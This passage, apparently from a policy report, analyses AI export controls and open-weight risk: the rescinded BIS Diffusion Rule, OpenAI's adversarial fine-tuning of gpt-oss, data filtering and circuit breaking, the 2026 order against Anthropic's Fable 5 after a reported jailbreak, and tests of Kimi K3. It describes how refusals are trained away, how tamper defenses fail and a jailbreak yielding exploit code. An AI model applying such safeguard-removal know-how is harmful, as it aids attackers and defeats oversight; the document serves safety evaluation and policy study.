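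The incentive to publish weights would have been strongest for ambitious developers outside the listed places, the ones BIS trusted least with advanced weights. The Indian company in the earlier example would have faced a presumption of denial on nearly every private transfer of its own model, including to customers at home, and could have avoided this by posting the weights online. There is no evidence of anyone doing this, since the rule was never enforced.

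Defenders of the exemption can reply that requiring a licence for published weights would have been worse. Publishers cannot block particular users from a download page, so the requirement would in practice have banned publishing weights, and the small research groups and companies that BIS wanted to protect would have lost their models. As with encryption, users could have turned to foreign developers, and a ban might have conflicted with the First Amendment.

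The reply is convincing for models that are no better than what people can already download, but much weaker for a model that would be the most capable ever published. If a leading American developer had released the weights of its best closed model in January 2025, every government and criminal group would have gained something they could not get for free elsewhere, so stopping the release would not have been futile. BIS already compared closed models with the best open one. It could have applied the same test to publication and required a licence only for the release of a model more capable than any existing open one. That would still have been a prior restraint, with the legal difficulties that brings, but it would have affected far fewer releases than a general ban.

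The control on closed weights could have provided time to prepare for more advanced models. BIS said it wanted to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the most advanced weights spread around the world. That is a reasonable aim if open models are six to eight months behind closed ones and somebody uses the interval well. But BIS could not control how long the interval lasted, because that depended on how soon a developer somewhere chose to publish comparable weights.

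### Unenforced in 2025, rescinded in 2026

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. A few days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it. Despite Akin's title, BIS had not yet rescinded the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS had said it would do so in a later Federal Register notice.

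The notice took eighteen months to arrive. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip exports that might have been the replacement. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that the department promised not to return to the Biden framework and called it "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule counted as a rule, and that BIS had not submitted it. GAO also found that the planned rescission was not yet ready for review, because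 Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out and the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

In mid-2026 another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, described the rule as unenforced but not formally rescinded. Classification 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, but the department imposed the restrictions by private letter.

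On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule that finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, though its main purpose was to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The new rule states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rescission was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) expected on 19 November.

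## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model as an attacker might alter it

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has 116.8 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, so the rule would not have controlled this model even if OpenAI had kept it closed. OpenAI's own tests were therefore the main check on the release, and the company ran the most important ones on versions of the model that it had deliberately made more dangerous.

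### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers of earlier open models estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published alongside gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this tests the wrong version of the model, because a determined attacker will retrain it before using it. In their study, the released model scored about zero on a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. That score reflects how the model treats an ordinary user and is almost no guide to what it knows. After further training, the model scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

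An adversarial fine-tuning test has two parts. Evaluators first train the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, to find out what it can already do. They then train it further in a dangerous field, to estimate how much ability an attacker could add. OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities intact.

The second part matters even if nobody intends harm, because much of the knowledge that helps a biologist or a security tester would also help an attacker. A company could train an open model to be better at laboratory work, publish the result, and unintentionally make a more dangerous model available.

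### The assumed attacker and the biology tests

The result of a worst-case test depends on who the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since one who could would have little use for it. OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's own training methods on the larger of the two models.

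For biology, they trained the model to make better use of a web browser and gave it specialist data. They then ran four main tests:

| Test | Task | Expert benchmark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the benchmark |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
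| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% for a strong expert; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the benchmark |

The model knew a lot of biology but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness is reassuring, since a novice trying to make a pathogen would probably need help with failed experiments. The results also depend on which experts are the benchmark. On the Tacit Knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested beat the strong individual expert, but none beat the experts' combined answers.

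Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The one-point lead means little, because they tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card, which covers the final version, o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge too.

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but usually by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long-answer questions, the differences between it and the other three were within noise. TroubleshootingBench was the only test on which it beat all three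 by a statistically significant margin. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a browser.

### The cybersecurity tests

The main cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes a file to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on that set. It scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

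The researchers also tried the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. OpenAI rated four of these easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them unaided. (The two documents disagree about hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with them, while the model card reports that none did.)

Extra training helped less here than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

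An attacker can also keep trying until something works. To estimate how far this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges the model solved within *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* reflects how much repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If *p* is 20%, solving 75% of the challenges takes seven attempts when the attempts are independent (*α* = 1) and 39 when *α* is 0.5.

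The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They thought this would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. But it might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, where nobody else would see the failures.

### How OpenAI got from the scores to a release

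OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities against its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for several kinds of risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

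OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it would not. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the model weights, though they accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

The case for rating the fine-tuned gpt-oss "below High" relies heavily on o3. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Outsiders can check the first claim against the published scores, but the second is much harder to check. METR (2025), a non-profit that reviewed the study's methods before the release, notes that o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. That 108-question test therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would class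 a model as High. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in this study, later gave some independent support for o3's rating, because o3 fell short of the expert benchmark there too.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for reaching High. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them.

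Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how far below High gpt-oss was. That margin matters a great deal for an open model because the developer cannot withdraw published weights. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology. OpenAI can still withdraw that product if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A model just below the threshold could therefore be acceptable as a hosted product but too risky to publish.

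### What the tests could have missed

A model may have abilities that testing fails to bring out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as the absence of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

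Still, OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the cybersecurity scores, and none added more than four points. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its Tacit Knowledge score. Few attackers in August 2025 would have had better training methods than OpenAI, so the study is good evidence of what most of them could have done with gpt-oss at the time.

The study is weaker evidence about later attackers, who have the same weights and better tools. Many of the model's cybersecurity failures involved poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which better surrounding software might correct. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that tracked a model's progress and delegated parts of the work improved performance. METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask reviewers to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. It gives the example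 of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on.

Closed models have this problem too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said of its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

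Krueger's statement is a little too strong for gpt-oss. A model that cannot complete an easy simulated attack is unlikely to manage a hard one on its own, so those failures provided some assurance. Such evidence gets weaker as models approach the threshold, because a small improvement in tools or training could then push them over it.

### A baseline that rose during the study

OpenAI's other argument for release was that gpt-oss was little better than existing open models. The baseline changed while OpenAI was still testing. At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then two other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI found in follow-up comparisons that these models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so their release had reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

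The argument is reasonable but limited, because once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the model became part of the baseline for the next developer. Small increases in risk can add up this way, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

The study is only partly useful for judging absolute risk, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models. They would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The existing open models may also have been more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the study does not show whether any of them would have reached High after fine-tuning.

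The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to make a pathogen, but they show that the open models of August 2025 soon stopped being a fair baseline. A developer making the same argument in 2026 would have to compare its model with newer ones, such as Kimi K3, which governments ran their own tests on.

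### Filtering the training data

If users can train away a model's refusals, a developer might be better off keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. To test whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. The two models scored similarly on biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect.

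More thorough filtering looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

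Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of the models' knowledge, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, the model had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these tests, and no better than chance on the second, but their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from scientific papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as long as models with the best existing defences added after training.

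That attack was small compared with the one OpenAI assumed. It took about 17 hours on two chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $100, or one ten-thousandth of a million-dollar budget. The comparison is rough because a larger model would cost more to retrain. The experiment suggests that filtering can make a cheap attack much less effective, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

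Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. This is a serious limitation for a model that can search the web, as gpt-oss can. The researchers reply that the model may add little, because someone who can find the information through a search tool could also find it without the model. This is less convincing if the user needs help understanding what they find.

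Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general assistant. But much of the skill needed to attack software is ordinary programming skill, and a model without it would be far less useful.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to train the finished model so that dangerous abilities are hard to recover. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods in earlier tests, trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model and compared the result with filtering.

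Before any retraining, the two defences worked about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering slightly better when the model had to assess each answer separately. The researchers then trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model for harmless purposes could therefore remove the defence by accident.

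O'Brien and colleagues likewise report that a few hundred steps of further training, and sometimes fewer, could consistently undo existing methods of tamper resistance. They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to confuse the model. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Circuit breaking still helped when combined with filtering. Models with both defences resisted answering even when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, which filtering alone could not do. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passage. A real attacker could do the same, so a developer who uses both defences still has to test what the model can do once they fail. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed the removal of safeguards among the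 main misuse risks of open-weight models.

### What a regulator could learn from OpenAI's tests

The study gives regulators a minimum estimate of what gpt-oss can do. If the fine-tuned model had helped novices create a biological threat, a government would have had strong grounds to oppose its release. Failing to find such help is weaker evidence that release is safe. OpenAI's model card describes the capture-the-flag scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially.

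A regulator could also have some confidence in the methods, because outsiders had reviewed them. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of those six and partly addressed the other, a request for clear criteria for High. Among other improvements, the review led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and to run the test again.

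But METR reviewed the study under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and final versions of the study, though METR says that its conclusions did not change. METR could make only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so a regulator could not treat its review as an endorsement of the release.

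Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. METR wants developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. Failing that, developers could give the thresholds to outside reviewers before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. Zhang proposes that developers also specify in advance which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skills, money and time, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. A regulator could require both. It could also have its own evaluators repeat the fine-tuning, so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer's scores.

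Even then, the regulator would have to decide how much capability is too much for an open model. Tse and colleagues found that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights. OpenAI used the thresholds it applies to all its models and weighed the results itself. Its tests can help in judging whether the benefits of publishing gpt-oss justified the added risk, but they did not measure those benefits.

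## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models: export control of hosted access

OpenAI had to judge how dangerous gpt-oss was before releasing it, because nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as hosted models on 9 June 2026, so it could still shut off access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted who could use them, and by the end of that night Anthropic had switched both off for every customer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the restriction the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

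Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Mythos Preview, from April, is a separate, earlier model.

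### From the letter of 12 June to the return of Fable 5

The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass ("jailbreak") Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model.

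At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

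On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of approved organisations, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 as they were.

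Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. (Some accounts give 18 days, which is the time until the controls ended, and others round up to three weeks.)

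Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic announced on 1 July that both models were available again, but it was still working with the government to readmit the rest of its Glasswing partners. Later that month the National Law Review described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions. So the government seems to have kept some say over who could use the model after it stopped requiring licences.

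### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR gives BIS power over items that might serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.

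Section 744.22(b) is an odd basis for a worldwide order because it concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreign persons. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending the requirement that far. Semafor reported another concern, that partners with access to Mythos, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company, were too closely linked to China. That concern fits the provision better, but it would justify only a letter about those partners. By comparison, the is-informed letter that BIS used to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 covered exports to China.

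Section 4817(b)(1) supports a worldwide control more easily but raises a procedural question. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to because it was an is-informed letter, S&P Global reported.

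Kessler's answer explains why BIS could act quickly under section 744.22(b), but not why Commerce could skip the process in section 4817, which would have to be the source of the order's worldwide reach. Commerce seems to have combined the speed of the first provision with the breadth of the second, and it's doubtful that either provision allows both.

### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

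Both provisions also apply only if something is being exported. For Anthropic's customers, that depends on whether answering a prompt releases technology to the person who sent it.

The essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that it does not, and finds support in BIS's guidance. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website and that companies have widely relied on them.

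In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. This suggests that the House also thought BIS lacked that power, but it isn't proof, because legislatures sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Commerce has not published its legal argument. The Harvard essay expects it to argue that the risk of distillation makes access a slow release of the technology. The essay responds that the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. That is a good answer for ordinary customers but a weaker one for a laboratory that sends millions of automated prompts to train a rival model. Such bulk querying would call for a control aimed at it, but Lutnick's order covered even a single question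 from a student.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, based on the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security has pointed out that if a model writes missile guidance code for someone in a restricted country, that person has received such information without access to the weights. In this case the provider has clearly released something. It can't know in advance which answers will contain controlled information, so it has to rely on filters. If the filters don't work, the government can argue that only a ban on foreign use will prevent illegal exports.

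But Lutnick's letter named the two models without identifying a category of outputs or the controlled items that those outputs would help someone build. The argument also concerns answers that the model has not yet given, which looks a lot like the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016.

It also depends on how badly Fable 5's filters had failed. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested eight other models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all eight could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2, and Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a large stake in the results, and its tests covered only what Amazon had shown, though the technique may have made more possible. Still, the government has published no evidence of its own, so the case for a blanket ban is weak on the public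 record.

Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, so American law has a precedent for controlling remote services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and it is far from clear that Commerce can do the same.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, ending most of what the company had asked the court to undo.

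### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic gave two reasons for switching the models off for everyone: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or an internet connection gives some idea of where a customer is, but the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States. A French engineer on a work visa in Boston could not use Fable 5, while a French colleague with permanent residency could. (Anthropic and much of the press wrote "foreign nationals", which suggests a wider group than the "foreign persons" the order covered.)

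Business customers would have made the sorting even harder. An American company would have had to check its own staff and, if it had built Fable 5 into a product, that product's users. Even a good check would have left Anthropic exposed to criminal penalties. If 100 million foreign persons had tried to use the model and the check had stopped 99.9% of them, 100,000 unlicensed users would still have gotten through.

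Commerce could have written a narrower order. A former Biden administration official recalled on ChinaTalk that the administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of its effect on business inside the United States. With that exemption, Anthropic could have blocked users by location and kept serving people in America. Some foreign users would have hidden their location, but the order would have done much less harm to Americans, who were not its target.

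The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could keep researchers who are needed to fix the safeguards from using the model. The letter of 26 June exempted foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. For four days, on the wording of the two letters, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but needed a licence for the version with more.

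Foreign staff at other companies also had reason to worry. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. The article says testing is a particular problem because an evaluator who asks an unreleased model about chemical weapons may receive controlled information in the answer. A foreign evaluator might therefore need a licence even if Commerce never restricts the model itself. The article proposes a published, risk-based system for vetting such employees.

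### If the weights had been public

Suppose Anthropic had posted the weights on its website on 9 June, and Lutnick had sent the same letter three days later. The published exclusion would very probably have put the weights outside the EAR, and section 744.22(b) applies only to items that are subject to the EAR. (The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exclusion even for the hosted model. That seems a stretch, since the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain the file.)

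Even if the letter had been valid, it would have achieved very little:

| Step taken in June 2026 | Effect on the hosted models | Likely effect had the weights been public |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off users | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night | Anthropic could close its own service and remove the download, but existing copies would still run |
| Readmitting approved users | More than 100 institutions regained Mythos 5 | Anyone with a copy would never have lost access |
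| Blocking the reported technique | Anthropic added a classifier that checks every request to Fable 5 | People running their own copies could leave the classifier out |
| Watching for further abuse | Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days | Anthropic would see only the customers of its own service |

Publishing Fable 5's weights would also have meant publishing most of Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model. Users could have fine-tuned away the refusals trained into Fable 5 and run it without the classifiers, which are separate from the model. Anthropic could therefore offer a public version and a restricted version only because it kept the weights. Hardware costs would have limited who could run a copy, but Commerce could not have adjusted that limit by letter.

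Cutting off hosted access doesn't undo everything either. Customers had Fable 5 for three days before the shutdown, and they kept the code it had written for them. Anyone who had saved its answers to train another model kept those too.

### Time gained and trust lost

The government's main claim is that the shutdown gave it time to harden its national security systems. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until that was done, which might take a few weeks. No public account shows whether the government finished by 30 June. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, presented the two weeks of work as protecting both American security and leadership in AI.

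Anthropic used the shutdown to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the shutdown improved security only slightly.

Anthropic might have made the same repair with the model still online. Whether the government gave it a fair chance to do so is disputed, and the House members asked Lutnick for the dates of any earlier warning. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such problems. For example, an order to block the reported technique within a week would have addressed the jailbreak without cutting off every user.

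Many of the people who lost access were trying to prevent attacks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. If the concern was that criminals would use Fable 5 to find software flaws, the restrictions also made defense harder, because the same model helps companies find those flaws first.

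Allied governments objected mainly to the uncertainty. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, American AI companies would suffer as well as their customers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign businesses lost the models in the middle of their work and usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the provider was obeying the law. They compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance.

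Kessler drew a different lesson, telling the House committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release, which President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June. The threat probably makes American developers more cooperative, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to doubt those developers' promises of continued service.

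Such customers can protect themselves against a ban by downloading a model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban made open models more attractive because no country can suddenly forbid their use, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese systems. The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence yet of how many customers have acted on it. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. Chinese open models had already been gaining users for eighteen months, so the figure doesn't show how much the June order added.

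The insurance is also incomplete. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A bank in Frankfurt that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it, but it would get no new versions, and its copy would fall further behind attackers' tools.

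## Kimi K3: governments test a foreign open-weight model

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Customers could use it immediately on Moonshot's service, and the company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot did not need American permission, and the voluntary US process for testing models before release does not cover Chinese models. American and British evaluators tested K3 anyway, but they had no power to delay its release.

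### What access the testers had

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were public. Two days later, the download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), still showed a countdown. Moonshot posted the files there on 27 July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. The model gpt-oss-120b can run on a single chip, but just holding K3's weights in memory would take 20 chips of the same kind. Few individuals can therefore run K3 themselves, though many companies and governments can.

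UK AISI and CAISI probably tested a hosted version of K3. SemiAnalysis reports that the model had been available on Moonshot's website and through its API since 16 July. The two agencies do not describe their arrangement or say whether Moonshot helped, only that K3's "hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the weights were already public, so it ran the model on cloud chips it controlled.

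Testers without the weights cannot repeat the adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, so the K3 scores apply only to the model as Moonshot served it. UK AISI had planned to test K3 again once the weights were out, but its list of posts included no further results by 25 November, four months after the release.

### What K3 could and could not do

The evaluators ran two main tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The model gets credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading and writing memory it should not be able to access. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

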